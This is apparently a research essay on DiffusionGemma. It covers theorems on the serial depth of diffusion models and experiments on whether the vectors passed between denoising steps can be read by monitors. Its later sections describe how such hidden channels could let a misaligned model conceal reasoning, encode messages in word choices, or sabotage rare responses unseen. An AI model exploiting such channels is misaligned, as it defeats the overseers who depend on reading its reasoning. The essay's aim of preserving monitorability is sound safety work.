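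A very short chain of thought doesn't help. If the model writes log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V) possible texts, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore contain a separate section for every possible text. Each section checks whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. All these checks run in parallel, so the depth stays fixed. Only one text passes, and the circuit outputs that text's answer. The same argument also limits block models, as discussed below.

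### Masked diffusion as a looped network

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) compares models that denoise a whole text at once with padded looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and have extra blank positions for working space. Each denoising step corresponds to one loop, and the tokens being filled in correspond to the blank positions.

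Looped transformers and diffusion models have almost the same computational power. A looped transformer can simulate a diffusion model with the same number of rounds and the same space. The reverse simulation also takes the same number of rounds, but it needs D times as many positions. A loop passes on a vector of D numbers at each position, while a denoising step passes on only a token, so the diffusion model has to spread each vector over D tokens. Svete and Sabharwal let D grow in proportion to log n, so the number of positions increases only by a factor proportional to log n.

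Known results about looped transformers therefore carry over to masked diffusion. With polynomially many tokens to write on, a model that takes a fixed number of steps can solve only the problems in AC0, a weaker class than TC0 that lacks majority gates. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of log n, the model can solve exactly the problems in NC. With polynomially many steps, it can solve only problems in P.

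To combine 256 shuffles in the card problem, a diffusion model could write the results for 128 pairs in its first step, then 64 results, then 32, and so on, finishing after eight steps and 255 tokens. An autoregressive model could write the combined effect of the shuffles so far, one token at a time, in 255 passes. Svete and Sabharwal proved that if both models get only about log n passes, diffusion can solve problems that chain of thought cannot, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. This is because the diffusion model can write about n tokens in log n steps, which gives Vⁿ possible texts, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check.

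A diffusion model can also imitate a chain of thought by filling in one token per step from left to right. This takes no additional steps, but T tokens of reasoning on an n-token prompt take up to T + (n + T)² positions, or 40,100 when n and T are both 100. Every position in a masked diffusion model attends in both directions, so the model needs extra positions to imitate attention that only covers earlier positions. A model with left-to-right attention doesn't need these extra positions.

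These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The model chooses which positions to fill. Choosing by confidence, as real samplers do, is enough.
- It can resample positions that it has already filled. Without this ability it needs more space.
- Numerical precision is fixed, and the positional encodings supply facts that the network couldn't work out for itself, such as the results of dividing one position number by another.
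- The weights are ideal for the task. Svete and Sabharwal prove that such weights exist, not that training would find them, and they suspect that transformers would find this kind of planning hard to learn.

The choice of positions is essential. Svete and Sabharwal also proved that if the sampler picks positions at random and the model's predictions are always perfect, the model can compute nothing outside AC0. A random sampler might fill in the answer first. A model with perfect predictions must then be able to produce the answer directly from the prompt, which means one pass is enough to solve the problem.

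Parallel writing probably offers little for problems like circuit value. Svete and Sabharwal list linear programming and several other problems that are as hard as any in P and would benefit from parallel writing only if NC equaled P.

### Why revising tokens saves space

A single block holds a limited number of tokens, and this limit matters as much as the number of steps. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) proves that a diffusion model can reproduce any circuit of depth d in d steps by computing one layer of gates per step. An autoregressive model that imitates the circuit gate by gate needs one step per gate.

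If the model cannot change tokens it has filled in, every intermediate result permanently occupies a position, so the text needs one position for each gate in the circuit. A model that can revise tokens can write each layer over the previous one, so it needs only enough positions for the widest layer, plus a short counter to track which layer comes next. Remasking, in which the sampler turns filled positions back into blanks, takes about twice that space because half of the text must hold the current layer while the model writes the next layer in the other half.

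Consider a circuit with 40 layers of 200 gates. The formulas of Jiang and colleagues give the following requirements, with one bit per token.

| Kind of model | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filled tokens stay fixed | 8,000 | 40 |
| With remasking | 412 | 41 |
| With revision | 206 | 41 |

Only the version with revision would fit within DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens and 48 steps. Its sampler would probably allow this, because it could accept a whole layer of confident results at once and wouldn't stop early while the draft kept changing. But the proof depends on building one particular circuit into the network's weights, and there is no reason to think ordinary training puts such a circuit into DiffusionGemma.

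Revision can also help when the model has enough space. For example, a model with revision can write a random string of n bits with an even number of ones in two steps, using exactly n positions. It first writes random bits but makes the last one 0, as in 1100. It then replaces each bit after the first with 1 if it differed from the bit to its left, and with 0 if it didn't. This gives 1010, and the number of ones is always even. Each new bit depends on only two old ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that a model without revision or remasking cannot do this in any fixed number of steps if its network is in AC0. The bits it writes last have to make the total even, and AC0 circuits cannot count ones accurately enough to ensure that. Dependence between tokens also causes errors when real models sample several at once.

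*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems that are closer to block diffusion because they keep the working area the same size as the problem grows. The first shows that a masked model that writes in fixed-size blocks can solve only problems in TC0 if it takes about log n steps in total. The proof lists every possible sequence of drafts and checks them in parallel, as in the argument for short chains of thought. The second shows that a random-token model with a fixed-size working area can solve every problem in NC1 if it takes polynomially many steps. This proof uses a 1980s theorem by David Barrington, which turns any NC1 computation into a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. One token records the combined shuffle so far, and at each step the model reads one bit of the input and updates that token.

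The two theorems allow different numbers of steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Rewriting itself removes a limit on the number of steps in a block. A masked model without remasking fills each of its C positions once, so it can use at most C steps per block, while a random-token model can keep rewriting the same C positions for as many steps as the sampler runs.

Zhou and colleagues also built a model around this idea. LED is a masked model with a second, rewritable draft, which it revises a few times before each permanent choice. When both were fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, LED averaged 68.5% on eight benchmarks, against 60.8% for ordinary masked diffusion. Two revisions per choice generally worked best, and scores on AIME 2025 fell considerably with three or four. LED's higher average suggests that rewriting is useful,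 but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth, since LED also learns to correct errors and uses more computation for each token.

### When extra steps add no depth

By contrast, *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) proves a limit on diffusion over continuous values, where the noise is a random shift in each number. The network learns the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. If a network in TC0 computes this function exactly, the whole diffusion model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps.

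The proof relies on how quickly such a process converges. With a suitable noise schedule, the difference between the model's output distribution after T steps and the true one is at most

c · q · (log T)³ / T

where c is a constant and q is the number of dimensions in the output. The bound doesn't contain n. If q is fixed, some fixed number of steps is accurate enough for every input length, and a fixed number of fixed-depth passes still has fixed depth. Running many copies in parallel and taking a majority vote then removes the randomness.

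*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to networks that approximate the score function well but not perfectly. Its bound adds a second term for the network's error, and the conclusion still holds if the total stays safely below one half. According to the paper, the result does not cover outputs whose number of effective dimensions grows with the problem, or networks that match the score function badly, perhaps because their developers trained them for something else. In the extreme case, Liu showed that a network free to ignore the score function could simulate any computer. The network moves the continuous values along fixed paths, and their position records the state of the simulated machine.

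The theorem about perfect networks is less surprising than it sounds. If a prompt has only one correct answer, a perfect denoiser must predict it even from pure noise, so it has the answer after the first pass. A network of fixed depth can therefore be perfect only on problems it can solve in one pass. Svete and Sabharwal's result about random order rests on the same point. Both theorems show that denoising adds no depth for a model that can find the answer in one pass, but they leave open what it adds for other models.

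Liu and colleagues also point to experiments in which adding steps stopped helping. In one early diffusion language model, 32 steps gave about the same perplexity as 1,024. But perplexity averages over ordinary text, most of which needs little serial reasoning. A Sudoku experiment they cite is more relevant. Filling in all the digits together worked on easy puzzles but failed on hard ones, and filling in one digit at a time worked best.

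*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why steps might add no depth. Flow matching is a method related to diffusion that turns noise into an image along a smooth path. At each of T steps, the network outputs a velocity, and the image changes by about 1/T times that velocity. Zhang and colleagues assume that the velocities are bounded and that a small change in the image causes only a proportionally small change in the velocity.

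Under those conditions the steps don't have to happen one after another. A parallel algorithm can roughly guess the entire path, run the network at all T points at once, and add up the velocities to get a better guess. The error shrinks very quickly as the algorithm repeats this. The number of rounds depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in its input, not on T, so the depth stays constant as T grows if that sensitivity is fixed.

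Self-conditioning removes this limit. After each step, the model also receives its latest prediction of the finished image. This prediction can change completely from one step to the next, so it can serve as a scratchpad. Zhang and colleagues proved that a very simple network can store a computer's memory in the prediction and carry out one operation per step, so it can solve every problem in P in polynomially many steps. The network meets the same smoothness conditions as before, so the additional power comes only from passing the prediction from one step to the next.

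They tested this with pictures of five lines that swap places over up to 50 stages, which is the card problem in visual form. The model had to colour each line correctly from start to finish. With ten steps, the self-conditioned model got an average of 49.84 stages right before its first mistake. The plain model, trained with the same amount of compute, reached 7.66 with six steps and stayed below 8 even with 50. The theorem alone doesn't explain the plain model's failure. Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of one such model at about 400. The number of parallel rounds in their bound is proportional to the sensitivity, so the bound probably allows more rounds than the 50 steps themselves take.

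### Which theorems fit DiffusionGemma

The theorems don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about what passes between steps and how well the network predicts.

| Result | What passes between steps | Main conditions | What more steps can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svete and Sabharwal | Tokens | Text grows with the problem; good choice of order | Up to all of NC in (log n)^k steps, for any fixed k |
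| Jiang and colleagues | Tokens | Network built for one circuit | One circuit layer per step |
| Zhou and colleagues, random tokens | A fixed number of rewritable tokens | Polynomially many steps | NC1 |
| Liu | Continuous values | Perfect network; fixed output dimensions | Nothing beyond TC0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Continuous values | Good network; fixed effective dimensions | Nothing beyond TC0 |
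| Zhang and colleagues, plain | Continuous values | Smooth network | Nothing beyond the network's own class |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-conditioned | Continuous values and a prediction | State grows with the problem | All of P |

Liu conjectured that diffusion on discrete tokens would stay in TC0 regardless of the network's quality, because a finite set of states can hold only limited information. Zhou and colleagues' later random-token theorem is a counterexample if TC0 and NC1 differ, although their model can rewrite its tokens any number of times and doesn't follow a fixed noise schedule.

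DiffusionGemma is closest to the two results in which steps add depth through rewritable tokens and self-conditioning. Its draft tokens jump from one word to another, so the argument about small, smooth moves doesn't apply to them. Its self-conditioning signal, as Google DeepMind describes it, is a probability-weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens in its vocabulary, passed through a small network. The model computes this signal at every position, even where the sampler has just replaced the draft token with a random one, so the signal can preserve information that the draft loses.

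DiffusionGemma also fails to meet other conditions of the constant-depth theorems. Its sampler doesn't choose positions at random, and its reinforcement learning stage was meant to do more than match a distribution. But the theorems of Liu and of Zhang and colleagues could apply to a block model that used continuous noise without self-conditioning, because the block's fixed length would give its output a fixed number of dimensions.

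Depth can also increase inside each step. A looped diffusion model runs the same layers several times before the sampler chooses any tokens. With R loops, a block goes through R × T × L layers instead of T × L, without extra weights. Liu and colleagues note that repeating a transformer's layers about log n times lets it solve problems beyond TC0. Unlike extra denoising steps, the loops pass whole vectors from one round to the next and produce no drafts in between. Even if people could read every draft, R × L layers of computation would separate each draft from the next.

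### A block as one large step of reasoning

None of these theorems covers a whole response from a model like DiffusionGemma, but a short derivation extends them. Suppose that only finished tokens cross the boundary between blocks. DiffusionGemma's design fits this description, because it computes the stored keys and values of a finished block from the block's tokens, not from its drafts or self-conditioning vectors. Each block is then a function of the text before it:

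xᵇ = F(prompt, x¹, …, xᵇ⁻¹, rᵇ)

Here rᵇ stands for the random numbers the sampler draws. In a block model, F runs L layers T times to produce C tokens. An autoregressive model has the same form, except that F runs the L layers once and produces one token. A block model is therefore a chain-of-thought transformer in which each step writes C tokens and has T × L layers. For DiffusionGemma, this is 360 layers when T = 12 and 1,440 when T = 48.

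If C, T and L stay fixed as the problem grows, F has a fixed depth and is therefore in TC0, like a single pass of an ordinary transformer. The problems that the whole response can solve depend on how many blocks it has.

| Number of blocks | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| Fixed | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | TC0 |
| A fixed power of log n | Within NC |
| Polynomial in n | All of P |

The second row follows from listing every possible text. A block has V^C possible values, a fixed number, so log n blocks give only polynomially many texts to check. The third row follows from adding up the depth of the blocks. The last row follows because the model could make at least as much progress in each block as an ordinary chain of thought makes with one token. If NC and P differ, the number of blocks needed for an inherently serial problem such as circuit value therefore eventually outgrows every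 fixed power of log n. Larger blocks and more steps per block can reduce this number by a constant factor but cannot stop it from growing.

This conclusion assumes that the number of steps, T, is fixed. A fixed block size guarantees this for a masked model without remasking, but T could grow with the problem size in a model that revises its tokens. Zhou and colleagues' theorem shows that a block of fixed size could then solve problems in NC1.

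A block that only rewrites tokens cannot go beyond NC1. For each of the V^C possible drafts, a circuit could work out in parallel which draft would follow at each step, then combine these transitions in pairs, as with the shuffles. For polynomially many steps, this takes depth proportional to log n. A self-conditioning vector of fixed size and precision doesn't change the argument, since it adds only a fixed number of possible states. Zhang and colleagues reach all of P by letting the image grow with the problem to hold more memory, but a 256-token block can't grow.

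### What the theorems cannot tell about 256 tokens

The constants these arguments leave out are enormous for a real block. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, or about 18 bits per token, so a 256-token block can hold about 4,600 bits. In the argument for log n blocks, the number of texts to check is then roughly n^4,600. This is a polynomial, so the theorem holds, but no one could build a circuit that large. The result therefore places the model in TC0 but doesn't show that a parallel shortcut could replace its serial computation in practice.

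The theorems also don't determine the largest problem that can be solved in one block. Any problem restricted to a finite set of inputs is in TC0, because a large enough table could list the answers. A circuit value problem with 100 dependent operations belongs to an inherently serial family, but 360 layers might be enough to solve it. That depends on how many layers each operation takes and how much information the model can carry between steps.

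Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even when a problem is hard in the worst case, a parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. The results about what diffusion can do show only that suitable weights exist, and a model can run many steps without having learned to use them. DiffusionGemma, for example, failed on Sudoku before fine-tuning.

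## Can the information passed between denoising steps be read?

Most of the information that DiffusionGemma, as released, passes between denoising steps can be read. Each step gives the next a draft of 256 tokens and a set of 256 vectors. Researchers have reduced each vector to a few words, and in one study to a single word, without much loss on standard benchmarks. They disagree about whether such evidence is enough to call the vectors readable. DiffusionGemma's estimated serial depth is 1.1 times that of standard Gemma 4 if the vectors count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

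### What one step gives the next

At the end of each pass, the network has a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The sampler divides the logits by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. It draws the draft tokens from these probabilities and also uses them to compute the self-conditioning vectors:

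S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E

Here ℓ stands for the logits, τ for the temperature and W_E for the embedding matrix, a table that gives each token its own vector. Each row of S is an average of the token vectors for one position, weighted by probability. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.7 and "9" 0.3. The draft can contain only one of them, but the row of S is 0.7 times the vector for "8" plus 0.3 times the vector for "9". In the next pass, a small network with 7.8 million parameters transforms this average, and the model adds the result to the vector for the draft token at the same position. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, the vector carries "a memory of its prior predictions and confidence metrics".

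Self-conditioning is older than DiffusionGemma. *SeqDiffuSeq* (2022), a paper on an earlier text diffusion model, explains that it makes up for information lost when each step mixes the previous prediction with noise. Models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA and Dream, lose even more. If LLaDA's sampler writes "8", the next pass can't tell whether "9" was a close second. If it leaves the position blank, the next pass receives neither guess and has to work them out again. Google DeepMind also uses self-conditioning to reduce the inconsistencies that arise when the sampler draws each position separately.

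The formula pulls the vectors towards word meanings. S can only mix token vectors, in proportions that are never negative and add up to 1, whereas an ordinary activation vector can point anywhere. When one token has nearly all the probability, the result is almost exactly that token's vector. A temperature below 1 strengthens this effect because it raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/τ. DiffusionGemma's temperature starts at 0.8 and falls to about 0.4 by step 48, where a token that was twice as likely as another becomes more than five times as likely. A block that finishes in 12 steps only reaches about 0.71, which turns a ratio of 2 into about 2.7.

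Despite this pull, the vectors may not be readable. The vocabulary has about 93 times as many tokens as each vector has dimensions, so the mixtures can vary in every direction, and tiny changes to thousands of small probabilities could in principle carry any message. The vectors for one block contain about 721,000 numbers, or 11.5 million bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 4,600 bits for the draft tokens.

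Training gives a better reason to expect readable vectors. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the correct token at each position, so the probabilities are forecasts of text. *Text Diffusion with Reinforced Conditioning* (2024) describes the usual way to train a network with self-conditioning. About half the time, the network predicts the text without self-conditioning. Otherwise it makes a first prediction, receives it as extra input and predicts again. Training adjusts the network only through the second prediction, so it doesn't directly push the first one to contain anything useful to the second. DiffusionGemma's released fine-tuning recipe likewise supplies the vectors for half the examples and sets them to zero for the rest.

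Other models may pass on vectors with weaker ties to words. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a model that sends a continuous vector along with each sampled token, and compares this vector to the hidden state of a recurrent neural network. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) classes this vector as a side channel that supplements the tokens without replacing them, a description that also fits DiffusionGemma's vectors. The Loopholing model is trained on single steps, and its paper suggests that training over several steps could make better use of the side channel. That would probably also make the vectors harder to read, because training would shape them to suit later steps.

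### Cutting the vectors down to a few words

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the vectors' content DiffusionGemma needs. At every position and every step, they kept the token probabilities above a threshold, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and computed the vector from the result. Suppose the model gives "river" 0.60, "stream" 0.25 and "canal" 0.05 at some position, with the other 0.10 scattered over thousands of tokens. A threshold of 0.03 keeps the probabilities of those three words and spreads the 0.10 evenly over all other tokens. The evenly spread part is nearly the same mixture every time, so it carries almost no information beyond its total probability.

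One version of the test kept a fixed number of tokens at each position, and another kept every token above a probability threshold. Engels and colleagues ran both with thinking mode on, using two coding benchmarks, problems from mathematics competitions and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The model scored as well as the unaltered version when it kept the top eight tokens, or every token with a probability of at least 0.03. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower the scores.

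The threshold keeps at most 33 tokens at a position, and just one where the model is confident. The test may overstate how much the model needs, since an even spread over the whole vocabulary is an unfamiliar input that could cause errors by itself. But the altered model still receives the exact probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so someone who reads the tokens without their probabilities has less information than the model does.

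### Are the surviving words readable?

A list of tokens helps a reader only if the tokens make sense in context. Engels and colleagues therefore ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each response could contain up to 1,024 tokens, and every block went through all 48 steps. They put each token that remained after each cut into the first of five categories that fit. The examples below are invented. In them, the finished text is "the river flows north", and "river" is at the position in question.

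| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Matches the finished token at this position | river |
| Adjacent token | Matches a finished token up to 10 positions away | north |
| Similar to final | Among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to the finished one | stream |
| Similar to adjacent | Among the 50 closest to a nearby finished token | south |
| Other | None of these | invoice |

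With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories, even in the earliest steps. With the top-eight rule, many fell into "other", especially in later steps, when the model is often nearly certain of one token but the rule still keeps seven more. Those seven are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The threshold result is better evidence because the threshold preserves performance and leaves few tokens unexplained.

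The 85% figure is far above what random tokens would give, since the four categories cover at most 1,071 tokens for any position, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary. However, the model's guesses aren't random. A model that had learned only which English tokens are common would often guess "the" or a comma, and these appear within ten positions of most places in ordinary prose. Some of the matches may therefore reflect little more than how common those tokens are.

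Tokens in the "other" category may still be readable. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may be guesses at a different wording, or intermediate results that the model uses in its reasoning. A legible intermediate result would count as "other" if it never reached the finished text. The classification also used everyday chat, whereas the benchmark tests used harder problems, so it doesn't show what the tokens are when the model most needs its extra steps.

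### One word per position

A replication in August 2026 found that much of the damage from keeping fewer tokens in the vector came from the sampler. With fewer tokens, DiffusionGemma often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The replication used a more cautious sampler, raising the step limit from 48 to 96, raising the starting and ending temperatures to 1.0 and 0.5, and cutting the entropy budget for accepting tokens from 0.1 to 0.02. With these settings, the model largely kept its performance even when the vector included only the most likely token at each position.

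The explanation is plausible because, before its reinforcement learning stage, DiffusionGemma produced similar loops at 48 denoising steps with unaltered vectors. In the replication, the altered vectors may have caused loops by giving the network inputs that did not occur in its training.

But the remedy also doubles the step limit. With more steps, the model can do gradually through its draft tokens what it might otherwise do through the vectors. The result shows that DiffusionGemma can work without the other candidates when it has more steps, but not that the candidates do nothing under the default settings, where severe cuts still reduce performance.

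### When the other candidates matter

The same study looked for tasks in which the vectors' less likely candidates affect the answer. In one, the prompt asks for any letter from A to W, followed by the letter three places later. DiffusionGemma usually answers "G, J". Partway through denoising, the researchers raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G in the lead. One step later, the leading candidate for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the network had applied the shift to a letter that wasn't the leading candidate.

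They then raised several letters at once. The corresponding answers rose together more often than chance would predict, so the model can apply the shift to several candidates in parallel. This ability seems narrow, since they found no significant effect when the task was to multiply by three or take an absolute value. The shift may work because, if the network represents letters as points on a circle, moving three places is a rotation, and a rotation acts on a mixture of points just as it acts on each point separately.

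Because the researchers planted the extra letters, that experiment shows what the network can do with them but not whether it uses them on its own. To test that, they asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence with the same words in the same order when read backwards. For the first few steps, the leading draft was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome. "All for one and one for all", which is a palindrome, started with almost no probability and gradually took over. When the researchers removed its words from the vectors partway through, it could fail to take over.

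In this case the vectors carried an alternative that changed the final answer, and keeping only the top word would have removed it. The alternative consisted of ordinary words, so someone who logged the top few candidates at each position could have seen it before the answer changed, although a threshold of 0.03 might have hidden its earliest stage. The authors found no case in which the vectors carried complex reasoning that they couldn't read, but they searched by hand, and a few examples can't show how often the vectors matter.

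Engels and colleagues could translate the vectors passed between steps into words, but they struggled when they used the same approach on vectors inside a step, in the network's middle layers. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect whether a concept is present in a network's activations, worked better in the replication. Probes for 56 concepts, trained on standard Gemma 4, largely worked on DiffusionGemma too. They can detect a chosen concept but don't give a readable account of the model's reasoning.

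### Google DeepMind's two tests

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, offer two ways to decide whether a point in a computation is readable. The first tests whether people, or language models in their place, can use the content at that point to answer questions about what the model is doing. For example, researchers can add a hint to a prompt and check whether a reader of the model's reasoning can tell that the hint influenced it. In a harder version, researchers search for questions that readers get wrong even though the content is known to contain the answer.

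Their second test is based on how training shaped the content. They expect content to be readable if training directly rewarded it for imitating human writing or looking good to people, and if other incentives were weak. On this test, they rank the intermediate steps of text diffusion models second among six kinds of content. The chain of thought of reasoning models ranks lower because reinforcement learning also pushes those models to write whatever helps them get answers right.

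The high ranking depends on how the diffusion model is trained. In typical training, the network takes one step from a noisy text, and its output is compared directly with human writing. If training ran several steps before the comparison, it would also shape the intermediate outputs to be useful to later steps, which would weaken the argument for the high ranking. DiffusionGemma's first training stage fits the one-step description fairly well. Its second stage generates whole denoising runs and rewards good results, which puts it closer to a reasoning model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their ranking in March 2026, before DiffusionGemma's release, so it doesn't settle where DiffusionGemma ranks.

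For doubtful cases, they also propose replacing the content with a paraphrase and checking whether the model still performs as well. This would catch some things that the cuts to DiffusionGemma's vectors miss. For instance, a model could hide a message in its choice between "river" and "stream". A threshold that keeps both words would preserve the message, but a paraphrase would probably destroy it.

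Neither test shows that people can follow the reasoning. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess changed but not why. Google DeepMind's technical report overstates the findings when it cites them as evidence of "algorithmic transparency". Engels and colleagues use that term for understanding how a model reaches its answer, and they think DiffusionGemma is less transparent in this sense than an autoregressive model. Their work on the vectors addresses only whether people can understand individual snapshots of the computation.

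### Redwood Research's rule

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. They call a point in the computation "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- The model started from pretraining that taught it to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
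- Virtually every possible output is a token that got its meaning from that pretraining, or a marker with a defined meaning, such as the end of a text.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as a different kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the outputs from later parts of the computation. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this, but state it separately because it matters so much.

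The drafts that LLaDA and Dream pass between steps can be read. DiffusionGemma's vectors can't, because an average of "8" and "9" isn't a token, and the original Gemma never received such averages in pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues add that even an average that exactly matched a token's vector would have a different meaning, because it would stand for a combination of plausible words rather than the next word in a text.

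The two groups therefore disagree about the general type of vector that DiffusionGemma uses, not only about the model itself.

| What passes from one step to the next | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning after reinforcement learning | Probably readable, but less so with more training | Readable, even if garbled |
| Draft tokens alone | Readable | Readable |
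| Weighted averages of token vectors | Readable | Not readable |
| Unrestricted continuous vectors | Depends on the training | Not readable |

Sheffield and colleagues use the name NLS depth for opaque serial depth measured between natural-language-rooted points. For one pass of a standard transformer with L layers, they approximate it as L · (4·log₂ D + log₂ N + 17). The logarithms come from five large sums in each layer, four that grow with the width D and one that runs over the N tokens of context. The 17 consists of 7 for a sum over the 128 numbers in an attention head, 2 because one of the width sums is four times as long as the others, and 8 for smaller operations. If only tokens passed between DiffusionGemma's steps, the depth of the whole response would be the depth of one pass. Because the vectors pass too, it is the depth of one pass times the number of steps.

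No interpretability result can change this verdict. Sheffield and colleagues know of Engels and colleagues' experiments and think such work is worthwhile, but they doubt it can fully replace readable reasoning and expect it to work less well as models grow. They also expect models that can do long calculations in vectors to develop less human ways of thinking, such as following several lines of thought at once. A misaligned model with this ability could more easily keep incriminating thoughts out of its text, especially since ordinary training already puts some pressure on models not to show them.

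The rule is lenient in other ways. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than a chain of thought, because many positions change at once and the drafts may look garbled. They therefore describe an optional extra condition that would limit how many tokens a model can produce in one pass. They think a sentence at a time would be fine but 10,000 tokens would be concerning. A 256-token block, perhaps ten sentences, is between the two, so whether token-only models with blocks of that size met the condition would depend on the limit chosen.

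They leave this condition out of their main definition because they don't expect it to make much difference. It could also be counterproductive, because a model that can pass on only a few tokens is under more pressure to pack extra information into each one, which could lead it to develop a hidden code.

### Choosing between the standards

The best argument for judging readability by experiment is that a rule based on a model's design can give perverse results. Redwood's rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, but doesn't count a vector that amounts to "probably river, possibly stream". If developers can read a model's intermediate states and show that whatever they can't read makes no difference, it seems wrong to ignore that evidence.

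Redwood's best argument is that the experiments measure what DiffusionGemma needs for typical problems, not what a model could do with the same channel. Sabotage might involve only a handful of unusual responses, which would barely affect a benchmark average. Engels and colleagues say their argument is "not airtight" and warn that researchers could mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless. Their results might not hold for a model with more reinforcement learning, and developers would have to repeat the tests on every new model after paying to train it. With Redwood's rule, developers can spot a possible problem while they can still choose a different design.

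The experiments are the better guide to DiffusionGemma itself, because they examined its vectors and found mostly forecasts of nearby words. Redwood's rule is safer for deciding which future models to build, since different training could turn those forecasts into something else. The low depth estimate also applies only if someone logs the intermediate states. At 12 steps per block, a monitor would have to read 3,072 draft tokens for every 256 in the finished text, plus any alternatives from the vectors. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this would make monitoring considerably more expensive.

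Developers could avoid much of the dispute by restricting what the released model can pass on. A sampler that sent forward only the most likely token at each position, without its probability, would remove the hidden capacity, so developers wouldn't have to argue that the model doesn't use it. The replication suggests that this would work on most tasks but require more steps. Setting the vectors to zero would go further, since only tokens would pass between steps, and should satisfy Redwood's main rule. DiffusionGemma's fine-tuning recipe already trains the network to predict text with the vectors set to zero, but running it that way could still reduce accuracy or speed.

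## Can unreadable state pass from one block to the next?

In DiffusionGemma as released, only finished text carries over from one block to the next. Each block starts from random tokens, so an unreadable run of passes ends when its block does. This limit comes from the sampling code as well as the network. Some newer designs carry vectors or unfinished drafts across the boundary, which could let an unreadable run extend through an entire response.

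### What crosses the boundary in DiffusionGemma

When denoising ends, the sampler keeps the most likely token at each of the 256 positions. Google DeepMind then updates the cache as follows:

H ← H ⊕ Encoder(x̂₀)

H is the stored keys and values of all the text so far, x̂₀ is the finished tokens, and ⊕ means appending. The encoder is the denoising network run with left-to-right attention, so the new entries depend only on the finished tokens and the existing cache, which was built the same way from earlier tokens. The sampler also resets the self-conditioning vectors to zero for the next block.

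In words, the longest path through two blocks looks like this:

- **As released:** finished text → drafts and vectors of block 1 → *finished text* → drafts and vectors of block 2 → finished text
- **With vectors carried over:** finished text → drafts and vectors of block 1 → *vectors* → drafts and vectors of block 2 → finished text

Suppose the model gave "8" and "9" similar probabilities at some position and then output "8". The next block receives no information about the "9". The cached keys and values can't be read directly, but anyone with the weights and the finished tokens can recompute them, as with an autoregressive model's cache.

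A simple test of whether hidden state crosses a block boundary is to stop the model after a block and start a new session with the same tokens as its context. Both sessions then draft the next block from the same random tokens. If only text crosses the boundary, their probabilities for the first draft should match apart from rounding errors.

### If the cache came from the last denoising step

DiffusionGemma uses about one pass in 13 to store finished blocks. A developer could skip that pass and make the model about 8% faster by keeping the keys and values from the last denoising step instead. Google DeepMind doesn't propose this, and the consequences below are inferences from the architecture.

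If a model passes only tokens between steps, the keys and values from the last step depend on the last draft and the earlier cache. As with an ordinary storing pass, a path that crosses the block boundary continues upwards from the layer where it crossed. The longest run of unreadable computation is therefore still one pass, provided people can read every draft.

Self-conditioning changes this. The vectors that enter the last step depend on the probabilities from the step before, which depend on earlier vectors, and so on back to the first draft. The cached keys and values would carry traces of that whole history into the next block, whose own vectors would pass them on. If the vectors don't count as readable, the longest run through K blocks of T steps would be

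K × (T − 1) + 1 passes

The total is slightly less than K × T because each crossing joins part of one block's last pass to part of the next block's first pass. With eight blocks, the run would grow from 12 passes to 89 at 12 steps per block, and from 48 to 377 at 48 steps per block. DiffusionGemma's average answer to the AIME problems took about 366 denoising steps over about 25 blocks, so about 340 passes could lie on one unreadable path.

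The same limit would apply to a token-only model if people could read only its finished text, because words the model removed from its drafts could still affect the cache.

It is unclear how much a model would use this path. DiffusionGemma learned to read keys and values computed from clean text with left-to-right attention, so keys and values from a denoising step would probably make it less accurate at first. Further training could restore the accuracy, but it could also teach the model to use the extra information they carry.

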